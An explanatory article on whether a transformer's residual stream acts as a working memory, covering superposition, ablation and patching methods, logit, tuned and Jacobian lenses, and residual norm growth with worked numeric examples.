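# Whether a transformer's residual stream works as a working memory for large features

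## The residual stream and the claim that it is a working memory

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models, handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token it carries a vector, a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues compared it to a memory in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Many researchers now describe the stream as the network's working memory, and some add that its large contents are the ones that last.

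People who study a model's internals spend much of their time looking at this vector, so it matters whether the description is right. If the stream works as a memory, a snapshot from halfway through the network shows what the model has computed so far and what later layers will use. Otherwise, the snapshot may show leftover results that no later layer uses.

### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from the input tokens to a prediction of the next token. Every token in the vocabulary has a learned vector, called its embedding, and the residual stream at each position starts as the embedding of the token there. The stream then passes through a series of layers (96 in GPT-3), each with an attention sublayer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the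 vocabulary, and another function turns the scores into probabilities.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention sublayer has several heads that run in parallel. At a given position, a head compares the stream with the streams at that position and all earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mix of information from them to the current stream. An MLP sublayer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes the dot product of the stream with one direction, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of another direction to the stream. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write an MLP's output as the sum of these contributions. "Reading" a direction means only responding to the stream's projection onto it, and "writing" means only adding a vector to the stream.

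In modern models, both kinds of sublayer read a copy of the stream that has been rescaled to a standard size. This rescaling is called normalisation, and a common version, RMSNorm, divides the copy by the root mean square of its coordinates. For a stream x with d coordinates, and leaving aside a learned adjustment to each coordinate, the sublayer therefore receives √d · x/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Doubling the whole stream leaves this input unchanged. How strongly a component reaches the sublayer depends on its share, meaning its size relative to everything else in the stream.

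González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, give the cleanest form of the update. For a single token, with l counting sublayers,

$$x_l = x_{l-1} + \delta_l, \qquad \delta_l = F_l(\mathrm{Norm}_l(x_{l-1})),$$

where F_l is either an attention sublayer or an MLP, and δ_l is the vector it writes. (An attention sublayer also takes in the streams at earlier positions, which this notation leaves out.) The starting value x_0 is the embedding e. Putting each line into the next gives x_1 = e + δ_1, then x_2 = e + δ_1 + δ_2, and in general

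$$x_l = e + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_l.$$

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier sublayers, each added with a weight of one. The comparison to working memory starts from this sum.

### Features and superposition

Single coordinates of the stream are a poor place to look for meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, rotating the stream and rotating every matrix that touches it to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions in the stream that represent some property of the input or the task, such as "this text is French". They work on the assumption that the stream is roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by a strength, and that the length of the stream's projection onto a direction, called the feature's magnitude, measures how strongly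 the feature is present. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares each direction to a slider, which attention heads and MLPs move up or down as the token passes through the layers.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list exceptions where representations are curved or spread over several interacting subspaces. They also warn that a direction which controls a behaviour need not be the only place where the model represents it. They give the example of refusal, where researchers can use a single direction to make a model refuse a request or stop it from refusing, but other structures for refusal may exist elsewhere in the network.

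A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, yet a language model seems to need far more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models fit them in anyway, by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. The price is interference. If the feature directions φ_1, φ_2 and so on have length one, and their strengths are α_1, α_2 and so on, then a component that reads along φ_1 picks up α_1 plus a little of everything else:

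$$\phi_1 \cdot x = \alpha_1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} \alpha_j\,(\phi_1 \cdot \phi_j).$$

The extra terms stay small as long as few features are active at once and none of the others is very large. A very large feature interferes with the reading of every feature whose direction overlaps its own, which is one reason size matters. Superposition is still a hypothesis in large models. The usual evidence for it is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues note that such neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

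### Where the memory comparison comes from

Elhage and colleagues mostly called the stream a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. They brought up memory when describing how layers can use different parts of the space to send different information to different later layers. "Once added, information persists in a subspace unless another layer actively deletes it", they wrote, and they likened the stream's dimensions to "memory" or "bandwidth". They added that bandwidth is probably scarce and that some components may delete old contents.

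This was an argument from the architecture. The models the paper analyses have at most two layers and no MLPs, so a feature has almost no depth in which to persist. The analysis also leaves out normalisation, on the grounds that it can be folded into the neighbouring weights up to a varying scale factor, but the question of size depends on that scale factor.

Current papers repeat the comparison between the residual stream and a working memory in nearly the same terms. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* calls the stream a "persistent computational workspace". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, introduces it as a "shared memory" for all layers, and Barez and colleagues write that it lets information persist from layer to layer. People who design new architectures also use the idea. González-Martínez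 and colleagues, for example, treat the whole path through the layers as a problem of storing and retrieving information. Most of these papers use the comparison as background to help the reader picture the architecture, and their experiments test something else or something narrower.

### What a working memory is

In psychology, "working memory" means more than storage. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory and Attention*, finds broad agreement among competing theories that the term refers to whatever keeps the mental representations most needed for the current task available for processing. Its capacity is small. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* recounts that George Miller estimated the capacity of short-term memory at about seven chunks of information, and Nelson Cowan later reduced that to about four. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch recast short-term memory as working memory to stress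 that people manipulate what they hold there when they reason or follow a sentence.

Working memory is small, so new content has to replace old content. *Removing information from working memory with a delay* describes updating as two processes, removing old content and adding new content, and reports an experiment by Dames and Oberauer that shows why removal matters. Participants saw up to six words, and after each one a cue told them either to remember it or that they could forget it. The words they dropped became harder to retrieve, and their memory for the remaining words improved. That improvement would be hard to explain if working memory had ample room.

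A working memory holds a few things, makes them available to current processing, and replaces them. An archive that keeps everything and is seldom consulted is a different kind of memory.

### Four claims in one

Applied to the residual stream, the comparison bundles together four claims:

- Features persist. Once a layer has written a feature, it stays active, in the same direction, over several later layers at the same token position.
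- The features that persist are the large ones, in magnitude or in share.
- Later computation uses them, so that removing or replacing one partway through the forward pass changes the output in a way that fits what the feature stands for.
- The network manages the store: room is limited, and some components delete old contents to free it.

Each of these claims can be true while others are false. A feature might last through forty layers and influence nothing, because the layers that would have used it came early. A small feature might determine the answer while a much larger one only sets the scale of the vector. A network with spare capacity could hold features and use them without ever deleting one. Information can also outlast the feature that carried it. If a layer reads a feature in one direction and writes the same information in a new direction, the network still has the information,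 but the first feature has not persisted by the definition above.

### What the equation leaves open

The expanded sum still contains every past write, but that does not establish the first claim. The sum is an identity that holds for any weights, including the random weights a network has before training, so it is not evidence of what a trained network does with its stream. A write can remain a term in the sum and still have no effect on later computation. This can happen in at least three ways.

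A later write to the residual stream can cancel an earlier one. Suppose one layer writes a vector of length 3 along some direction and a later layer writes the opposite vector. Both terms are in the sum, but the stream's component along that direction is zero, so subsequent layers cannot detect the first write from it.

Later writes can also outweigh an earlier one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention Residuals* that adding every output with the same fixed weight makes the stream grow with depth and dilutes each layer's contribution. If every write had length 1 and was at right angles to all the others, the stream would have length 5 after 25 writes and length 10 after 100. The first write would still have length 1, but normalisation would scale it down with the rest of the stream, so the next sublayer would receive it at a tenth of the stream's total length. Real writes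 vary in length and overlap, so the actual figures will differ, and a later component can compensate for a small share with larger weights. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) builds an alternative architecture around the difference between burying content and erasing it. The model has a scratchpad from which sublayers can erase stale content, which an ordinary stream may leave "merely buried under later writes".

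Information can also remain in the stream without any component reading it. A component responds only to the directions its input weights pick out, so a write orthogonal to all of them has no effect on it. Elhage and colleagues show how to check this for any two layers by multiplying the output weights of the earlier layer by the input weights of the later one. A product near zero means that the earlier layer has almost no direct effect on the later one, even if its output is still in the stream. A layer also cannot select which earlier write to read. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the example of layer 30, which cannot go back and read the output of layer 3. Layer 30 receives only the current total, so it can use information from layer 3 only if that information survived every addition in between.

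Some leading models have in fact given up the plain sum. According to Kimi (2026), the 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals, the method of Chen and colleagues, in which each layer takes a weighted mix of earlier outputs and sets the weights itself. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, cites a small but consistent gain in performance for about 4% more training cost. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) takes a different route and widens the stream into several parallel copies, which each layer mixes before adding its output:

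$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l).$$

Here A_l combines the copies into one input, C_l spreads the output over them, and B_l mixes them. The rows and columns of B_l each sum to one, so the total across the copies still grows by addition, as in the older design, but repeated mixing can shrink the differences between copies. Findings about the ordinary stream may therefore apply only partly to such models. The gains are also weak evidence that the plain sum is an awkward way to keep early results available. Chen and colleagues report that their method also evens out the training signal across layers, which could explain some of the improvement.

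Researchers have proposed four views of what the stream does. The first is that it is a shared store, open to every layer, in which large features last longest. The second is that only a small part of the stream, the J-space, is a working memory. The J-space consists of the activations that can be made by combining a few vectors, each linked to a word the model is disposed to output. The third view is that each layer revises the stream on the way to a prediction and that the network stores little in it. The fourth is that the largest activations, called massive activations, regulate the network and carry little content. These are coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical one.

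## How persistence, magnitude and causal role are measured

Different measures of whether a feature is large, persistent or used can rank the same features in opposite orders. For example, an invented stream has three active directions, A, B and C, all at right angles to one another. A is always 100, B is +10 or −10, and C is +2 or −2, with every combination equally likely. The next layer gives A, B and C weights of 0, 0.5 and 20. When B and C are both positive, it receives 0.5 × 10 + 20 × 2 = 45. The weights include the usual effect of normalisation, so this total will change if the length of the stream vector does.

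### Magnitude

The simplest measure of a feature's size is the projection φ · x of the stream x onto the feature's unit direction φ. In the example, the projections have sizes 100, 10 and 2. The largest, A's, has the same value on every input, so it carries no information about the input. The usual mistake with this measure is to take a large projection as a sign of a lot of information.

Share takes normalisation into account:

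$$\text{share}(\phi) = \frac{|\phi \cdot x|}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

After normalisation, the projection a sublayer receives has size √d times the share, where d is the number of coordinates. The example stream has components of length 100, 10 and 2 at right angles to each other, so its length is √(100² + 10² + 2²), or about 100.5, and the shares are about 0.995, 0.100 and 0.020. The shares add up to more than one because lengths at right angles combine by their squares.

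Variance explained measures how much of the variation between inputs lies along a direction:

$$\text{variance explained}(\phi) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi \cdot x)}{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_i)}.$$

Suppose feature A never varies, feature B has variance 100 and feature C has variance 4. A then explains none of the total variance, B explains 96% and C explains 4%. These shares depend on subtracting the average activation first. If a researcher skips that step and calculates shares of the average squared activation instead, A appears to account for 99% because its constant activation is large.

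To measure how well many features together approximate the stream, researchers compare the squared error of the approximation with the total variance. A large dictionary of vectors can fit part of any activation by chance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore reports only the variance that its chosen vectors explain beyond what an equally large set of random vectors explains.

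### Persistence

To measure persistence, researchers have to recognise the same feature in two layers. One way is to train a sparse autoencoder on each layer, which is a tool that splits an activation into a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature φ in one layer is then paired with the feature ψ in the next layer that has the highest cosine with it:

$$\cos(\phi, \psi) = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\phi\rVert\,\lVert\psi\rVert}.$$

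A cosine of one means that two directions are identical, and zero means that they are at right angles. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the best match among 65,536 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.07, so random directions are very unlikely to produce a match of 0.7. But real features are not random, and unrelated ones would look alike if every direction in both dictionaries contained a piece of the same large constant. A low cosine can also mislead, because two dictionaries may divide the same content differently. Barez and colleagues list instability between training runs among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. A crosscoder avoids matching features between dictionaries by describing several layers with one shared set of features. It still gives each feature a separate direction in every layer, so researchers have to check whether those directions agree.

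The cosine compares two dictionaries and does not show whether the matched features are active at the same time. For that, researchers can measure co-activation, the proportion of tokens with the feature active in layer l on which its match is also active in layer l + 1:

$$P(b_{l+1,t} > 0 \mid a_{l,t} > 0),$$

where a and b are the strengths of the two features and t is the token position. This figure needs a baseline. If the second feature is active on 30% of all tokens, two unrelated features will co-activate 30% of the time.

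High co-activation also fails to distinguish a feature that stayed in the stream from one that a later layer wrote again. The additive form of the stream offers a way to separate them. For a fixed direction φ and a later depth m,

$$\phi \cdot x_m = \phi \cdot x_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{m} \phi \cdot \delta_k,$$

where δ_k is the output of sublayer k. The first term on the right is what was already there at depth l, and the sum is what later sublayers added or removed. If the sum is near zero, either the feature was left alone or later sublayers erased it and restored it, and the individual terms show which.

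Some measures compare whole layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses centred kernel alignment, which compares the similarities among vectors in one layer with the similarities among vectors in another. The score would still be perfect if all the vectors had rotated together between the layers. The measure can therefore show that two layers organise words in the same way, but not that a feature has kept its direction. A layer that reads one fixed direction would lose the feature after such a rotation.

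### Ablation

Ablation tests causal role by removing something and running the rest of the network. For a single direction, zero ablation deletes the projection, and mean ablation sets it to its average value m̄ over a reference set of texts:

$$x_{\text{zero}} = x - (\phi \cdot x)\,\phi, \qquad x_{\text{mean}} = x - (\phi \cdot x - \bar m)\,\phi.$$

The effect is the change in the output or in the model's prediction error. In the example, mean ablation of A changes nothing, because A already equals its average. B and C both average zero, so mean ablation removes them. Removing B changes what the next layer receives by about 5. Removing C, the smallest of the three, has the largest effect, a change of about 40.

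Zero ablation of A gives a different result. Without A, the stream's length falls from about 100.5 to 10.2. Normalisation then enlarges everything else by a factor of 9.9, and the next layer receives an input of about 444 instead of 45. In a real model, an input so far outside the usual range would probably ruin the computation, even though A carried no information.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
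| Size of projection | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Share of the stream | 0.995 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| Variance explained | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| Effect of mean ablation | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Effect of zero ablation | 399 | 5 | 40 |

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived a formula for this effect. When researchers ablate a component that writes just before the final normalisation, the score of the correct next token changes by

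$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, both proportional to the stream's length, and ΔDE is the change in the component's own contribution to the score. For A, that contribution is zero and S/S′ is 9.86, so the score changes by (9.86 − 1) × 45, or about 399, entirely because the other directions are rescaled.

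Real components also change the scale, usually by much less. Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small research model, and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct answer. Normalisation enlarged the rest of the stream on all of these tokens after zero ablation, on 98.75% after mean ablation, and on 90.66% after resample ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on an unrelated text. Mean ablation therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

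*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the reference texts and keep whatever is constant. These methods are therefore suited to measuring the information about the input that a feature passes to later layers. Zero ablation also tests whether the network depends on the constant part, which may matter for massive activations. It is a poor default, because zero has no special meaning to a model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) acknowledges this problem with its main experiments, which use zero ablation, and repeats them with mean ablation as a check.

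Mean ablation can also go wrong, because the average may be a value that never occurs. C is always +2 or −2, but its mean is 0. Suppose a neuron in a later layer responded to the square of C. That square is always 4, so it carries no information about the input, yet mean ablation would change it to 0 and produce an effect. Resample ablation would have no effect, since every real value of C has the same square. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains more generally that mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many real ones.

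Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information that the model needed, from "spoofing", the insertion of misleading information. To keep spoofing low, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions. They tested this on GPT-2-small, with sentences in which the model had to identify which of two people received something. For the median component, their method had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation and 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation. They attribute the rest to spoofing. The choice of replacement can therefore greatly change the measured effect, though these percentages come from one task on a small, old model and may not carry over to current models.

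A feature can matter in ordinary use and still show little effect when researchers ablate (remove) it, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, though the amount varied widely from token to token, and they attribute perhaps 30% of it to normalisation.

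### Patching

Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For a single direction, it replaces the projection φ · x with the projection φ · x′ from the other run:

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x + (\phi \cdot x' - \phi \cdot x)\,\phi.$$

Researchers usually choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a person's name. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes copying activations between them in either direction. Copying from the altered prompt into the original shows which activations are enough to break the behaviour, and copying the other way shows which are enough to restore it. Because the inserted values come from a real run, patching tends to disturb the model less than zero or mean ablation does.

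A successful patch need not show how the model normally works. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites earlier work in which patching changed a model's behaviour through a dormant pathway. For example, suppose the component along a direction u is +1 or −1 depending on the property under study, but no later layer reads u. Later layers do read a second direction, r, but the component along r never varies in normal operation. A researcher who patches along the diagonal between them, (u + r)/√2, from a run where the u component is −1 into a run where it is +1, lowers both components by 1. The change in the r component alters the output, even though the model was not using r to represent the property.

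### Why a probe can find information that the model never uses

A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property of the input from an activation x. A linear probe computes w · x + b, and training can produce any direction w that helps the prediction, whether or not a later layer reads that direction. In the patching case above, a probe with w = u would identify the property perfectly, though no later layer reads u.

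A probe can also succeed by picking up something correlated with the property, or by learning the labels largely on its own. Barez and colleagues describe a check for the second problem, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. A large difference suggests that the activation contains the property, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

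Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by deleting the probe's direction and checking whether behaviour changes. This method, called amnesic probing, is zero ablation along w and has the same weaknesses. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged behaviour does not prove that the information was unused, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Reading an activation as words also does not show whether the model uses the information, so the residual stream viewer presented in *MicroLens* (2026) lets users edit an activation and rerun the model.

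### Three lenses

A lens turns an activation from the middle of the network into a ranked list of words. The logit lens does this by treating the activation as if it had come from the last layer:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l)).$$

Here h_l is the residual stream after layer l at one position, norm is the model's final normalisation, W_U is the unembedding matrix, which produces the token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The method assumes that every layer represents words along the same directions as the final layer, which is roughly true in late layers but often false in earlier ones.

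To correct for this mismatch, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, train a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)).$$

The tuned lens is trained to bring its probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. It predicted the output of models with up to 20 billion parameters better than the logit lens did. But a lens trained to match the final output can predict the answer from correlated clues before the model has computed it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* later found this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the tuned lens often skipped intermediate steps. In early layers, its advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the bias term b_l, which is the same for every input.

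The Jacobian lens, which the same paper introduced, starts from a causal question: if the stream at layer l changed slightly, how would the final stream change? Suppose a researcher adds a small vector ε to the stream at position t. At the same position or any later one, t′, the final stream changes by approximately

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\,\varepsilon.$$

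The derivative is a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j says how much coordinate i of the final stream changes per unit of change in coordinate j at layer l. For a single token, the additive update from one sublayer to the next gives this matrix a simple form. Each sublayer passes the change along and adds its own response to it, so if G_k is the derivative of sublayer k's output, counting sublayers from just after layer l up to the last, K, then

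$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_l} = (I + G_K)\cdots(I + G_{l+2})(I + G_{l+1}).$$

The identity matrix I leaves a vector unchanged. If every G_k were zero, the product would equal I and the Jacobian lens would reduce to the logit lens.

The Jacobian differs from text to text, because what a change does depends on the context. The lens therefore averages it over texts, over starting positions, and over the same and later positions:

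$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right].$$

The average keeps what a direction tends to make the model say in general and smooths out how one passage happens to use it. The standard lens uses 1,000 texts of 128 tokens. For Sonnet 4.5 the derivative stops at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the word lists noisier. The last step applies the averaged matrix to an activation, followed by the model's usual output operations:

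$$\text{Jacobian lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)).$$

*REVEAL* (2026) points out that the derivative of the normalisation depends on the context, so averaging derivatives of the stream gives a different result from averaging derivatives of the token scores.

Each token also has its own direction at layer l. If w is the token's row in W_U, the token's score before normalisation is w · (J_l h_l), which equals (J_lᵀw) · h_l. The vector v = J_lᵀw is the token's lens vector, and its dot product with the stream indicates how strongly the stream disposes the model to output the token, immediately or later.

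A derivative describes small changes, yet the lens applies it to the whole activation. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show when this is justified. If activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the averaged Jacobian would exactly equal the slope of the best linear prediction of y, the average final stream at the current and later positions:

$$J_l = \mathrm{Cov}(y, h_l)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h_l)^{-1}.$$

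Real activations are not Gaussian, and no linear map can reproduce the nonlinear response of the remaining layers. In Qwen3-8B, both sources of error grew with distance from the output, which would explain why the lens gives mostly noise in early layers. A small minority of position pairs supplies most of the average. Yan and colleagues got better readings by keeping only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest derivatives.

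In the Gaussian case, the averaged derivative is a regression slope, which complicates a common explanation of why the lens works. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* argues that regression picks up concepts that later layers are merely likely to compute, while a derivative shows only what is in the stream now. But any advantage over regression must come from departures from the Gaussian case or from differences in what each lens is meant to predict. The review also notes that versions restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only slightly in quantitative tests, which suggests that much of the lens's advantage comes from including later positions.

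The Jacobian lens may not suit every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, whether fitted on 30 texts or 150. Ten texts were enough for it to beat the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5, so having too few texts is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *MicroLens* found that on Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, the Jacobian lens picked up answers a layer or two before the logit lens.

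### Swaps and matched controls

Lens vectors let researchers replace one concept with another in the middle of a forward pass. Let v_s be the lens vector of the concept already present, such as "spider", and v_t that of its replacement, such as "ant". Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix V. The stream's lens coordinates are c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse, (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. They are the two amounts of v_s and v_t that together best reproduce the stream. The swap exchanges them:

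$$h_{\text{swapped}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c) = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s),$$

where σ reverses the order of the two coordinates. Everything at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

The pseudoinverse is necessary because lens vectors overlap. Suppose v_s = (1, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8) and the stream is (5, 0), which is five units of the first concept and none of the second. The dot product with v_t is 3, which wrongly suggests that the second concept is present. The pseudoinverse gives the correct lens coordinates, (5, 0), and swapping them produces a stream of (3, 4), which is five units of v_t and still has length 5. When the two lens vectors have equal lengths, as here, a swap never changes the stream's length, so it avoids the rescaling that distorts zero ablation. Researchers sometimes double the strength of a swap, which loses this advantage.

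A swap can change the answer without changing the model's intermediate reasoning. If the vector for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", replacing it would directly alter the number of legs in the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* checks for this by also swapping the answer vectors and comparing the layers at which each swap works. If the concept acted only through its overlap with the answer, both swaps should work at the same layers. Errors in the lens vectors matter more for swapping than for reading, because a swap with inaccurate vectors leaves part of the old concept behind and adds whatever else the new vector contains.

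Any large enough change to the stream will affect the output, so researchers compare a swap or an ablation with a random change of the same length. If the intervention adds a vector Δ, the control adds ‖Δ‖r, where r is a random unit vector. This is a weak test when used alone. In 4,096 dimensions, a random change of length L typically moves the projection onto any given direction by only about L/64, so a change along almost any direction that a later layer reads will have a larger effect than the control. Changes of equal length can also differ in how unusual they are. In the earlier example, a change of 10 is within the normal range along B but is five times the normal size along C.

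Better controls use directions that the model itself uses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* splits its vector for a concept into a part built from a few lens vectors and the remainder, rescales both to the same length, and compares their effects. Both parts come from real activations that represent the same concept, so a difference in their effects is harder to attribute to length or to an unnatural direction.

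## First view: a shared store where large features last longest

The first view takes the memory comparison almost literally. Layers put features into a common store, where they stay until some component removes them, and any later layer can read them. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) states this strongly, saying that the additive update "ensures that information is preserved and incrementally refined across depth". But later writes can cancel or outweigh earlier ones, so the better case for the view rests on two facts about trained networks. Many components share a limited number of dimensions, which creates pressure during training to manage the space. The stream's norm also grows with depth, which shrinks the share of each feature already in it and gives large features an advantage.

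### Many writers, few dimensions

Elhage and colleagues expected space in the residual stream to be scarce because so many neurons share it. One MLP sublayer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLPs have already written to the stream, so there are 100 earlier neurons for every dimension, and another 100 later ones that may need to read what they wrote. This count excludes the attention heads, which also read and write. However, the token embeddings and the output matrix of a large model mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions, so most of the space is free for the layers in between.

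A count of neurons gives only an upper limit on demand, because many neurons are inactive on any given token and several can write the same thing. If features are in superposition, the space used depends on how many are active at once, which could be far smaller than the number of neurons. A more direct test is to enlarge the stream and see whether the model improves. *Residual Matrix Transformers* (2025) did this by storing the stream as a matrix, which allows it to grow without changing the model's size or its computation per example. Models with larger streams used data and computation more efficiently, so space seems to be scarce in ordinary models.

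Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some components free up space in the residual stream. Some neurons had output weights pointing nearly opposite to their input weights, so they would subtract what they read. Some attention heads attended mainly to the current token and wrote back roughly the negative of what they read there. Both might remove information routinely to free up space, or they might remove particular content only in certain contexts.

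### Why the stream gets longer

In GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the stream's length grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. Researchers measured this in 2023 by running dozens of prompts through the model and recording the length at every layer and token. They left out the first token, where massive activations occur and the growth follows a different curve. Most of the other models they tried also had long stretches of exponential growth. In the smallest GPT-2 models, growth was faster than exponential, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI, the stream shrank near the last layers.

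Exponential growth is odd in a network with normalisation, because every sublayer receives an input of standard size and a larger stream does not by itself produce larger outputs. Later layers must write more in response to inputs of the same size, and in GPT2-XL their weights seem to cause this. In the attention sublayers, the matrices that convert what a head reads into what it writes grow with depth at about the same rate as the actual outputs. When the MLPs were given random vectors of standard size, their outputs grew at the expected rate from layer 30 to layer 43. This is harder to explain, because none of the individual MLP weight matrices grew that fast. Part of the growth came from a rising proportion of active neurons.

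The researchers favoured the explanation that outweighing old content is easier than deleting it. Suppose a feature has length 10 in a stream of length 20. After normalisation, the next layer receives the same input as if the feature had length 20 in a stream of length 40. Deleting the feature takes a write of −10 in the first case and −20 in the second, so no single write works for both, and −15 would leave −5 or +5 behind. To outweigh the feature, the layer only has to write something large, whatever the scale. Deletion is still possible, as the models whose streams shrink at the end show, perhaps because the typical length at a given layer is predictable enough for training to build it into the weights.

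*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives the growth from each layer's need to have any influence at all, so it may have nothing to do with clearing out old content. After L unrelated writes of length 1, the stream has a length of about √L, and the next layer must write about that much to be able to overwrite it. That output makes the stream longer still for the layer after it. The paper also suggests that the extra size comes from the learned scaling factors in the normalisation. Training often exempts these from weight decay, the penalty that keeps other weights small, so large outputs may incur very little penalty.

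### How quickly an old feature fades

Whatever its cause, growth dilutes anything that no later layer renews. If the stream's length is multiplied by g at each layer and a feature's magnitude stays fixed, its share after n layers is

$$\text{share}_{l+n} = \frac{\text{share}_l}{g^{\,n}}.$$

The table applies the GPT2-XL rate, g = 1.045, to a feature of length 10 and a feature of length 2 in a stream of length 20.

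| Layers later | Length of stream | Share of the feature of length 10 | Share of the feature of length 2 | Length needed for a share of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 16 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 32 | 82 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 41 |
| 48 | 165 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 83 |

Both features lose half their share about every 16 layers, so the larger one is always five times the smaller. What its size buys is time. If later layers need a share of at least θ to read a feature reliably, a feature that starts with share s lasts for

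$$n = \frac{\ln(s/\theta)}{\ln g}$$

layers. With θ = 0.05, the large feature lasts 52 layers and the small one 16. This is the precise sense in which large features last longest. The advantage is only logarithmic, since doubling a feature's initial size adds 16 layers however large it was to begin with.

A small feature can last as long as a large one if later layers keep adding to it. To hold its share of the stream constant, they have to add 4.5% of the feature's current length at each layer. Discussing the GPT2-XL measurements, the researchers suggested that the stream's growth lets most old information fade without any component deleting it, while a few dedicated circuits amplify what much later layers will use. One commenter added that this would limit most communication to nearby layers, which would make networks easier to analyse.

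Components that can amplify features in this way are common. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models. In their terms, an enrichment neuron writes roughly the same direction it reads, and a depletion neuron reduces the direction it reads. Enrichment neurons dominate the early and middle layers, while later layers tend more towards depletion. Gerstner and Schütze think the enrichment neurons mainly build up representations of concepts when a model recalls facts. The weights alone cannot show whether these neurons also keep old features from fading.

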